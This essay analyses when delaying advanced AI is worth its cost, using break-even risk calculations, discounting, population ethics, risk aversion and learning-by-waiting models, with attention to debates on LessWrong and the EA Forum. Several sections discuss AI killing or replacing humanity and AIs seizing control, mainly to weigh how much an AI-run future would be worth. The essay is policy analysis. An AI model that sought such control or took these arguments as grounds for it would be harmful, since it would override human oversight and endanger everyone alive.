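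Discounting future benefits can favor launching before the catastrophe risk is gone, even when hardly anyone dies during the wait. Suppose ordinary medicine had already cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, but a launch would still make life twice as good. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 11%.

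All these results assume a constant discount rate, but people often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. Someone who felt the same way about launching AI might set a date, postpone it when it came, and then postpone the next one too.

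### Jones's reversal

In Jones's model, placing more weight on the future can make people either much less or much more willing to risk extinction. Births add weight to later years because more people are alive to enjoy them. In his main case, the discount rate minus the birth rate is 1% a year. He then lowers this to −0.45%, so births add more weight to later years than discounting removes.

The break-even reductions in the table solve his equations for a one-year delay and a starting risk near zero, assuming that γ is 2 and that AI brings infinite consumption.

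| Effect of AI on mortality | Highest acceptable risk, main case | Highest acceptable risk, less discounting | Break-even for a one-year delay, main case | Break-even for a one-year delay, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.29 points | 0.08 points |
| Halves it, from 1% to 0.5% a year | 30% | 91% | 0.72 points | 0.51 points |

If AI doesn't reduce mortality, infinite wealth raises welfare mainly in the early decades, before ordinary growth has brought utility close to its ceiling, but extinction destroys the later decades as well. With less discounting, each year counts 0.55% less than the one before, after allowing for deaths. Total welfare with AI is then 7 ÷ 0.0055, or 1,273. Infinite wealth contributes only 1 ÷ 0.0255, or 39, of that, so the highest acceptable risk is 39 ÷ 1,273, or 3.1%.

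If AI halves mortality, each year counts only 0.05% less than the one before, and total welfare with AI is 7 ÷ 0.0005, or 14,000. Total welfare without AI is still 1,234, so launching is better at any risk below 91%.

Much of that total comes from population growth. Jones assumes a fixed birth rate, so halving mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After a century the population is 65% larger than it would otherwise have been, and after five centuries it is 12 times as large. If one counts only people alive today and doesn't discount their later years, the highest acceptable risk is 52%.

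Jones argues that the acceptable risk can be large even without faster population growth. He imagines a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles, and someone who gives all years equal weight would accept a risk of up to 50%. Accepting a risk of 91% for the same doubling of lifespan would require endless population growth.

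A lower discount rate makes a one-year delay easier to justify, whether or not AI reduces mortality. When AI halves mortality, the extra deaths during the year are equivalent to 0.5 points of risk at any discount rate. The rest of the harm from delay is a year without infinite wealth, which matters less when the future counts for more. A low discount rate can therefore weigh strongly against a permanent ban but not against a one-year delay.

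### Whether progress brings the end closer

Over very long horizons, the result also depends on what eventually ends humanity. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots quality of life over time and measures the value of the future by the area under the curve. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left. If quality of life is rising, it is then higher at each date than it would have been.

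Suppose life is ten times as good in humanity's final years as it is now. If an outside event such as the death of the sun sets the end date, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's quality with an extra year at the final quality, a net gain worth nine years at today's quality. But if progress itself leads to the end, for instance through a technology that destroys humanity soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year at today's quality without gaining one at the final quality.

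Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. In this example, advancing it is worthwhile on average if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. A discount rate can favour advancing progress even if doing so brings the end a year closer, because reaching the better years earlier may count for more than losing a year.

A year's delay in AI deprives some people alive today of the chance of a longer life, because they will age on the same schedule unless medicine changes it. The calculation should therefore still count deaths from old age, even though Ord's argument undermines the further claim that delay makes humanity's whole future worse. Delaying dangerous AI while safety research continues also differs from slowing all progress equally, because it allows more safety research to be done before that AI arrives and may prevent humanity's early end altogether.

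### Continuing background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing a catastrophe is less valuable in a more dangerous world, although the opposite seems natural. If humanity survives AI but still faces a high risk from other dangers, it probably won't last long, so it gains less from surviving AI.

With a constant background risk of 1% a year, humanity would last another 100 years on average. Removing one percentage point of AI risk therefore adds an average of one year to its future. The table also gives the break-even reduction for a one-year delay, assuming that life after launch is much better than now, that the starting risk is small and that only humanity's survival matters, not ordinary deaths.

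| Yearly background risk | Average time humanity has left | Value of removing one point of AI risk | Break-even reduction for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.1 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 points |

One reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now but soon fall to a very low level, perhaps because advanced AI protects people from other dangers. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts that the evidence supports it. If it is true, preventing a catastrophe becomes enormously valuable again. But the break-even reduction for a delay stays about the same, because it depends on the background risk during the wait. Suppose that risk is 1% a year before launch and 0.001% afterwards. Removing one percentage point of AI risk then adds about 1,000 years to humanity's expected future,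 but delaying launch by a year loses about as many, because of the 1% background risk.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that even a constant risk may be far below 0.1% a year. The economist Nicholas Stern used that figure, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks it is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected time left is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. This corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018%, not the average of 0.055%. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes the expected future longer than the average risk suggests, because most of the expected years come from the possibility that the risk is low.

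For people alive today, a constant background risk that AI cannot change has the same effect as a discount rate of the same size. A risk of 0.1% a year would cut the life expectancy after launch that Bostrom uses from 1,400 years to 583, and a risk of 1% would cut it to 93. If AI would remove the risk, deaths from that risk during a delay count as deaths caused by the delay. A background risk of 0.1% a year would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the break-even reduction for each year of delay.

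## Deciding whether future generations count

Most of the calculations so far count only people alive today or during a delay. Counting everyone who might ever live can make the break-even reduction in catastrophe risk for a year's delay millions of times smaller.

### Two answers from *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second's delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

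These numbers seem to demand speed, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during the delay, while extinction loses all of them. If the future lasts a billion years, a percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1% of that, or ten million years of delay. In general,

break-even reduction = years of delay ÷ years the future lasts

A one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0000001 percentage points, compared with 0.75 if only people alive now count and AI could avert every death. The number of people per star cancels out, just as the world's population did in the simple formula, so only the length of the future matters.

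To last a billion years on average, humanity would need a yearly extinction risk of about one in a billion, and Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall very low. Even if it does, the ten-million-year figure doesn't mean anyone should wait that long, because other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's rule therefore ends the wait once another year would add as much danger as it removed. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Barnett suspected that many effective altruists would let 90% of people die, for example of ageing, to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. One reply was that people who care most about the distant future should stop waiting when a further year lowers the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 points. This threshold is far higher than 0.0000001 points because it allows for other dangers, such as nuclear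 war.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a second answer for people who take a person-affecting view. He first supposes that nobody alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. The six billion people then alive would each lose about 40 years to extinction, or 240 billion years of life in total. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 2.4 billion years, only about a third more than the 1.81 billion that the world lost to deaths in 2023. On this assumption, Bostrom calls reducing extinction risk very important but "not completely dominating".

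Bostrom then argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs coming in time below 1%. If success meant a billion years of life, a 1% chance would be worth ten million years to each person, and the 40 ordinary years would hardly matter. People who die during a delay lose the same chance, so a one-year delay again breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.75 percentage points, and a reduction of one percentage point is worth 16 months of delay instead of ten million years. He concludes that people with this view should put more emphasis on speed, while still balancing it against safety.

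Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean what is lost through delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Astronomical waste*, later authors typically use the phrase to mean what would be lost through extinction.

A person-affecting view also leaves it unclear who counts. Bostrom notes that any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so almost no one who is not yet conceived would be born under every option. Taken strictly, the view therefore ignores a child born in 2030 whom AI kills in 2035, though many people who care little about distant generations would still want to count that child. Including such children makes little difference for a one-year delay, but ten years from now they will make up more than a billion of the people a catastrophe could kill.

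### Weights between the two views

In 2025 Barnett debated these trade-offs on LessWrong, in the comments on Katja Grace's post *Winning the power to lose*. A commenter who favoured slowing down estimated that a year's delay would break even if it cut catastrophe risk by about 0.1 percentage points when everything is included, or by about 0.002 percentage points if human deaths are the only harm from waiting. For comparison, about 0.7% of people die each year.

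Dividing 0.7 by 0.002 gives 350, so the commenter treats a catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. This gives future generations the weight of almost three trillion lives, which is far less than Bostrom's 10²³.

The ratio of 0.7 to 0.1, which is only seven, is a poor measure of how much the commenter values the future, because nearly all of the 0.1 comes from the danger of waiting. The commenter assumed that the United States was already acting strongly against the risk, and put the chance of a shock that leaves less careful actors in control of AI at about 1% a year. If such a shock raised catastrophe risk by ten percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 percentage points.

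Other figures in the argument were guesses about what most people would accept. The last column is based on the assumptions that deaths are the only harm from delay and that AI could prevent all of them.

| Position | Break-even reduction for a one-year delay | How bad a catastrophe is, compared with everyone alive dying |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 0.7 points | 1 time |
| The commenter's guess at common sense | 0.1 points | 7 times |
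| Another commenter's guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 points | 70 times |
| The commenter's own view, deaths only | 0.002 points | 350 times |

The figure for common sense partly reflects a belief that people mind the deaths of children more than deaths from old age, so it overstates how much weight common sense gives to future generations. The commenter was thinking of people's children and the next several generations, not of people living millions of years from now.

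Barnett thought common sense was closer to one point, which gives future generations no weight. He pointed out that people spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, that governments run up debts, and that birth rates are falling. The commenter replied that society also spends very little on ageing research. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine, and even campaigns against smoking, slow the damage that makes up ageing, and the commenter partly conceded. In any case, spending is poor evidence of how much people care about future generations, because people can buy healthcare for themselves but no household can noticeably lower the risk of extinction.

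Barnett and Nanda discussed a ten-year pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point, or 0.1 points a year. Whether that pause breaks even depends on the weights. It falls short if only people alive now count, exactly breaks even at the guess for common sense, and easily exceeds break-even at 0.01 or 0.002.

One objection to a high threshold is that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to get benefits a year sooner would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The reply is that people wouldn't face this choice every year, because once AI had greatly lengthened lives, few other decisions would involve risking human survival to extend the lives of people already alive.

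### Superintelligence in 2034 or 2100

Liron Shapira, who argues for pausing AI, compared the expected value of superintelligence in 2034 with that of superintelligence in 2100. He gave it a 50% chance of going well in 2034, which he considered generous, and a 70% chance in 2100, after 66 more years of safety research. He valued a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars, roughly the yearly output of a trillion Earths. From this he subtracted 10²⁴ dollars, or 1%, for the deaths and suffering during the wait. He counted a bad outcome as the loss of a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, or 10¹⁸ dollars, which is too little to affect the result.

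Launching in 2034 is then worth 0.5 × 10²⁶ = 5.0 × 10²⁵ dollars. Launching in 2100 is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 10²⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ dollars, which is 39% more.

Half a percentage point of extra safety, instead of 20, would be enough to make up for the delay, because a 50.5% chance of 99% of the value is worth about as much as a 50% chance of all of it. The result depends on the assumption that a 66-year delay loses only 1% of the value at stake, which is reasonable only if future generations account for nearly all of that value. People alive today would lose most of what they stand to gain, because only about 12% of them would survive the wait under the rising death rate used earlier. Even with the extra 20 points of safety, their average chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 50% to about 8%. Shapira doubted that any reasonable choice of numbers would change his conclusion, but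 leaving out future generations reverses it.

A commenter objected that civilisation might collapse while it waited. That would reverse the result only if the chance of collapse were above about 0.5% a year, five times the 0.1% in Binder's example. The commenter also doubted that a universe run by AI would be worthless. If such a universe were worth more than 95% as much as the good outcome, launching in 2034 would be the better choice. Shapira agreed that someone who thinks it would be good should want to rush.

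### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett's main challenge to the impersonal case for delay rests on this possibility. An AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxy itself, whereas an asteroid might leave Earth with no intelligent life. Barnett calls the AI case a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but if the AIs' lives had value, the long future would not be lost. The argument from *Astronomical Waste* would then no longer apply, and the risk to people alive today would have to be weighed against the lives AI could save.

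Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, since in both cases everyone alive dies and others take over. He thinks people who see an astronomical loss only in replacement by AI are valuing the human species for its own sake. That preference is coherent, but it isn't the impartial concern for welfare that utilitarians claim to have.

Suppose an AI-run future is worth a fraction *v* of a human-run one. Avoiding a takeover then saves only 1 − *v* of the future's value, so

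break-even reduction = years of delay ÷ (years the future lasts × (1 − *v*))

With a billion-year future and *v* = 0.9, a one-year delay breaks even at 0.000001 points instead of 0.0000001. For the break-even point to reach 0.75 points, the two futures would have to be equal in value to within about one part in 7.5 million. David Denkenberger objected in a comment on Barnett's post that the two are extremely unlikely to match so closely.

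Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control by a few years or centuries, which is very little on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger also thinks that humans will probably lose control eventually, but replied that even a tiny chance of keeping it leaves astronomical stakes. Under the formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the break-even reduction only to 0.0001 points, which is consistent with his reply. But his reply assumes that human control would be better on average. If nobody can tell which future would be better, the astronomical stakes could count either for or against preventing a takeover.

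**Consciousness.** AIs might have no experiences, and so no welfare. Bostrom calls a world of such AIs "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this objection wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce moral value. Many effective altruists accept theories on which the right computation is enough for consciousness, and he has seen few of them argue that AIs will lack it. Dylan Richardson replied that AIs may be conscious in ways nothing like a human life, for instance in brief episodes that end with each task. He offered 50% as a random guess at the probability of something like this. If half the possible AI futures contained no value and the other half were as good as human ones, *v* would average 0.5, which would only double a very small break-even reduction.

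**AI values.** Even if AIs are conscious, they might do little of value with the galaxy. In a comment on Barnett's post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that nearly all future value will come from deliberate attempts to create it, not from side effects of economic activity. He expects that thoughtful humans, after long reflection, would agree more with one another than with AIs, whose training may leave them with odd and specific goals. Barnett replied that AIs learn from human data, that most humans aren't utilitarians either, and that a large population of AIs might have more total welfare than a small number of very rich humans.

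Another commenter, Rohin, proposed a toy model in which a million possible sets of values fit human moral concepts, and humans and AIs each hold a random sample of them. The human sample certainly includes Rohin's values, because Rohin is human. If each sample contained 1,000 sets, the AI sample would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including them. People who want the future to reflect their own values therefore have a reason, apart from favoring their own species, to prefer human control. The model is very simple, but it answers the claim that not knowing what AIs will value leaves us no reason to prefer a human-controlled future to an AI-controlled one.

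In the 2023 discussion, one of Barnett's critics guessed that AIs that seized control would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50% to 90%. Barnett found it bizarre to expect less from AIs trained on human writing than from aliens. Even if he is right, a *v* of 0.3 or 0.9 barely weakens the impersonal case for a short delay.

Critics complained that Barnett treated AI and human civilisations as equally valuable without evidence, then accused anyone who disagreed of prejudice. Barnett answered that the uncertainty doesn't favour either side, so neither delay nor speed should be the default.

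But people who keep control can still create worthy successors later, as Greenblatt noted, and they probably couldn't regain control once they lost it. Suppose an AI-run future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human-run one. Its expected value is then the same as that of a human-run future. If people kept control until they knew which was true, and handed it over only in the good case, the expected value would be 1.5 times as high. On an impersonal view, complete ignorance about AI values is therefore a reason to wait, provided that people can learn the answer and would act on it.

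Barnett's argument also doesn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AIs could survive without people. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop running too.

Barnett adds in his January 2026 post that history doesn't support a general rule of caution before momentous changes. He doubts, for example, that humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly. However, history could hardly prove caution about extinction right, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett couldn't call AI's harms unpredictable while treating its medical benefits as guaranteed.

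### Acting without choosing a view

Many people will find neither view fully convincing, because both have consequences that are hard to accept. A strict person-affecting view implies that it doesn't matter whether people who don't exist yet will be tortured, and a strict impersonal view can imply that the eight billion people alive today count for almost nothing compared with future generations.

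People unsure whether future generations count can first check whether their choice depends on the answer. A one-year delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% passes the break-even test either way. A one-year delay that lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8% fails if only people alive now count and AI could prevent every death. On an impersonal view, which also counts future generations, it passes if waiting adds less than 0.2 percentage points of other danger.

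When the views disagree, one method is to multiply the value that each view gives an outcome by one's confidence in that view, then add the results. The impersonal view nearly always determines the result, even if the arguments for it are weak, because it counts so many future lives. If the future could hold 10²³ lives, 12 trillion times the present population, someone with only one-in-a-billion confidence in the impersonal view would still have to treat extinction as 12,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

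This result assumes that a life is worth the same amount on both views, but neither view provides a way to convert its units into the other's. Another method therefore gives the views equal stakes. It assigns one unit of value to the future lives of everyone now alive on the person-affecting view, and one unit to humanity's entire future on the impersonal view. The break-even reduction is then the average of the two views' figures, weighted by confidence in each view.

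The table applies both methods to a one-year delay. It assumes that the future lasts a billion years, that AI could prevent all deaths, and that waiting adds no danger.

| Confidence in the impersonal view | Break-even if every life has the same value | Break-even if the views have equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |
| One in a billion | 0.00006 points | 0.75 points |
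| 1% | 0.0000001 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 0.0000001 points | 0.38 points |
| 90% | 0.0000001 points | 0.075 points |

Assigning equal stakes prevents a tiny probability from determining the result, but the result is then the same whether extinction would prevent a trillion lives or 10²³. Someone who cares about future people has good reason to think the number matters.

A third method does not need a common unit. It imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over policies. Delegates for the impersonal view want time for safety work, and delegates for people now alive want fewer deaths. They might agree to hold back only the most dangerous systems, while allowing medical AI and funding research into ageing. In one earlier example, a one-year selective delay of this kind broke even with only a 0.04-point reduction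 in catastrophe risk, even when future generations were given no weight.

For people who think the risk is high, whether future generations count may not affect what they should support now. One participant in the LessWrong debates would delay vastly superhuman AI by about ten years even if only people alive today counted, and would use weaker, controlled AI to reduce deaths in the meantime. The same person saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much to reduce the risk as is justified when counting only people alive today.

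## Allowing for risk aversion

Most of the calculations so far treat 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, and a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Many people would reject one or both of these assumptions. Someone may turn down a gamble on 1,400 years because they value the later centuries less than the next few decades. Someone who values every year equally may still refuse to risk the years they have. And someone willing to gamble with their own life may object to a gamble that could kill everyone at once. People call all three attitudes risk aversion, but they change the calculation in different ways.

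### When extra years lose value

Bostrom lets the value of a life grow more slowly than its length, as *x*^(1 − γ) for *x* remaining years. This γ applies to years of life and is separate from the γ for consumption used to value lost growth. If immediate death counts as zero years, launching now beats never launching when

(1 − catastrophe risk) × 1,400^(1 − γ) > 40^(1 − γ)

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1 − γ). The table does not include discounting, and its middle column shows the same rule applied to a simpler gamble.

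| γ for years of life | Highest risk of death worth taking to double one's remaining life | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% |
| 0.35 | 36% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 30% |
| 1 or more | none | none |

Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, which he takes from health economists' estimates of how people value lives of different lengths. These studies typically find that value rises with length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, which puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35.

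Readers can use the middle column to check these values against their own preferences. Bostrom expects few people to accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, even with a $10,000 bonus. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse it, but would accept if the chance of dying were below 40%. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of dying has a γ of about 0.85, and should accept a risk of at most 42% for the 1,400 years.

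Studies of ordinary lifespans can't show how people would value 1,400 years. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings, and the power function assumes that each one multiplies the value of a life by the same amount. Researchers have also fitted an exponential function, under which the value of a longer life approaches a ceiling. The power function usually fits better, but the two can give similar values over a normal lifespan and very different ones beyond it. For a 1,400-year life, Bostrom's power function gives a highest acceptable risk of 93%, while an exponential function with the same risk aversion at 40 years gives 77%. For a life of a million years, the power function gives over 99.9% and the exponential function still gives 77%.

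Bostrom gets broadly similar delays with both functions. But he also discounts later years by 3% a year, which makes the long life worth only about 65 years at today's quality, even though he assumes that life becomes twice as good. At that value, the two functions can't give very different results. He notes that the exponential function can imply much more caution when the discount rate is low.

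The bottom row of the table doesn't describe anyone's real preferences. Someone with a γ of 1 who counted death as zero years would refuse an operation with a one-in-a-million risk of death, even if it would add decades to their life. This result comes from ignoring the years a person has already lived. If an average person counts those years too, the possible outcomes are dying at 33, living to 73 and living to 1,433. The highest acceptable risk is then 79% at a γ of 1 and 44% at a γ of 2. At a γ of 0.9, it rises from 30% to 82%.

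For a short delay, the γ that Bostrom uses makes little difference. At a starting risk of 10% and a mortality hazard of 0.75%, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.61 percentage points when every year counts equally, 0.56 points when γ is 0.26, and 0.52 points when γ is 0.35. People who wait a year are still gambling on the same long life, so the exact value of that life hardly affects the break-even point.

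### Disliking the gamble itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for people who dislike gambles even when every extra unit of a good is worth the same to them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets equal pleasure from each new species. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

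Ordinary expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A simple version raises that chance to a power *k*. If *k* is 2, Sheila gives the 100 species a weight of 0.5², or 0.25, so the risky reserve is worth 25 species to her, compared with 49 for the safe one. She prefers the safe reserve at any *k* above about 1.03.

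If someone is choosing between a certain 40 years and a gamble on 1,400, and values every year equally, this rule lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 91% when *k* is 1.5, 83% when it is 2 and 69% when it is 3. In this choice, a *k* of 2 has the same effect as a γ of 0.5, so nobody could tell from a person's answer which of the two attitudes they had.

Risk aversion is a much stronger reason to reject AI altogether than to delay it by a year. At a starting risk of 10%, an average person has a 90% chance of reaching the long life if launch is immediate. If 0.75% of people die during a one-year delay, the risk must fall by 0.68 percentage points to keep that chance at 90%. Apart from the small value of the extra ordinary year, *k* doesn't affect this break-even point, because everyone prefers a larger chance of the same long life.

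### An argument for extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule to challenge longtermism, the view that ensuring a long and good future should be among our highest priorities. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, pay to make extinction less likely, or pay to bring about a painless end to humanity. In his model, the future may be a billion happy years, a billion miserable years, something in between, or extinction within a century. The happy future is worth 10¹⁹ excellent years of life, and the miserable one is equally bad. The chance of the happy future is one in 100,000, and the chance of the miserable one is one in ten million. The chance of extinction is 1% if the donor does nothing, and either donation changes it by one in 100,000.

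By ordinary expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly best, because it adds about a billion excellent years on average. The ranking reverses for someone with a *k* just above 1.5, who would value Sheila's risky reserve at about 35 species. At 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 0.00000003, while the miserable one, though a hundred times less likely, gets about 0.00000015, almost five times as much. Preventing extinction makes both long futures slightly more likely, so it does harm on this measure, and the painless end ranks best.

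The argument then extends to people who don't mind risk themselves. Pettigrew describes a lead hiker who is roped to seven others she can't consult and must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone choosing for others should give extra weight to the most risk-averse. Buchak goes further and would have the chooser adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, unless the chooser knows the other person's attitude. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew says he offers this as a challenge to longtermism and not as an argument for hastening extinction.

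The result depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. If the chance of the miserable future were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, then in the same model preventing extinction would be best for any *k* up to 200.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also reply that extinction is a poor way to avoid misery. Someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Hardly anyone would cooperate with a peaceful extinction, and violent methods could make misery more likely. They give the example of rushing to build advanced AI, which might take control from people without killing them. A delay that makes AI safer could reduce the risks of both extinction and a miserable future, so Pettigrew's argument gives risk-averse people no clear reason to oppose it.

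Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also offer a different explanation of the hiker's choice. Most people think it is wrong to expose others to serious harm without their consent, and that is reason enough to turn back. The same principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

Future people raise a further problem, because today's choices affect who they will be and how they will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can either have a child now, who would face a risky life and grow up cautious, or have a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up adventurous. The cautious child's attitude to risk favours having the child with the safe life, and the adventurous child's favours having the one with the risky life, so the rule condemns whichever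 choice the parent makes.

### Everyone dying together

If AI were certain to kill one person in ten, 830 million people would die and 7.5 billion would survive. If it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the average number of deaths would be the same, but everyone might die. Jones's model and Bostrom's basic models treat these two cases alike. Bostrom says in a footnote that his catastrophe risk could also represent, more generally, the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

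This footnote prompted the LessWrong reader to object that the model would also approve of killing 97% of people to benefit the other 3%. Most people would find that deal horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild and have children, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive.

Bostrom denied that he considered a 97% risk acceptable, and answered that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. The deal would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to find the deal worse than the gamble in some respects, and the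 last shows that a dislike of inequality can favour everyone sharing the same fate. But they don't address the point about survivors, which is the main reason to fear a catastrophe more than the same number of separate deaths.

This fear can make the break-even reduction much smaller. Suppose a planner applies Buchak's rule, with a *k* of 2, to the number of people who reach the long life, instead of to each person's own chances. At a starting risk of 10%, launching now scores 0.9² = 0.81. After a year's delay, 99.25% of people are left, and the score is 0.9925 × (1 − risk)². The two scores are equal if the risk has fallen to 9.66%, so the break-even reduction is 0.34 percentage points. That is half the 0.68 points that apply when people consider only their own chances. With a *k* of 3, the break-even reduction is 0.23 points.

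The planner may then choose a delay that is worse for the average person. If a year's delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9.5%, an average person's chance of reaching the long life falls slightly, from 90% to 89.8%. The planner still prefers to wait because the extra deaths are certain and occur separately, while the catastrophe would kill everyone.

Respect for people's own attitudes to risk can't justify overruling them in this way. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) argues that such respect requires judging each person's prospects before combining them across people. That method may not work when the choice affects who will exist. The planner avoids this problem by first adding up everyone's welfare in each outcome, but that approach needs a different justification. One is that people value things that only survivors could continue, such as families,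 languages and humanity itself. A planner who has already given weight to future generations for this reason should be careful not to count it twice.

### Waiting to learn

People who don't mind risk at all can still have a good reason to go slowly, if a mistake would be permanent and they expect to learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a planner who cares only about average results. Each part of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. In each sector, the planner should adopt it when

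this year's gain > chance that it is harmful × yearly chance that the harm appears if so × chance of being unable to switch back × everything lost afterwards

The planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year in which nothing goes wrong. If the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and harm would appear at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without harm lower that chance to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest.

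Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. Suppose the new technology now produces 10% more than the old one, a sector has a 50% chance of being stuck with it, and the damage would be twice its output. The planner discounts future output by 6% a year, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 3%, the planner should adopt it once the chance that it is harmful falls below about 3%. If it grows by 5%, the chance must be below about 1.5%. The threshold is lower because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short wait loses little of them.

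This model counts only output, so it leaves out deaths during the wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If people learn about harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and reversible use may be the better way to find out.

Whether information is worth a delay depends on what people can do with it. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of being lethal, and a year of research would detect a fifth of lethal systems without making any of them safer. The risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to 8%, much more than the reduction needed to break even. But if people must abandon a lethal system for ever, they get only their ordinary 40 years, and the delay lowers average life expectancy by about eight years, from 1,260 to 1,252. If they can repair the system and launch it soon afterwards, the delay raises life expectancy by about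 19 years. Bostrom's safety tests are valuable partly because a failed test in his model leads to more safety work.

Buchak's rule can lead people to reject useful opportunities to wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. Someone with a *k* of 2 would prefer extinction on both planets to this gamble. They can end civilisation on their own planet now, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to end it on both. They lose nothing by waiting, but under the rule waiting scores −15.5 and acting now scores −2. This is a reason to be wary of the rule in decisions about delay, where much of the benefit may come from new options.

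In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by using a technology. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. No other kind of rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk within the model. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

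The proof does not establish what pace is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and companies have learned a great deal by building them. That experience is weaker evidence about systems that could kill everyone, because there might be no chance to learn from the first failure.

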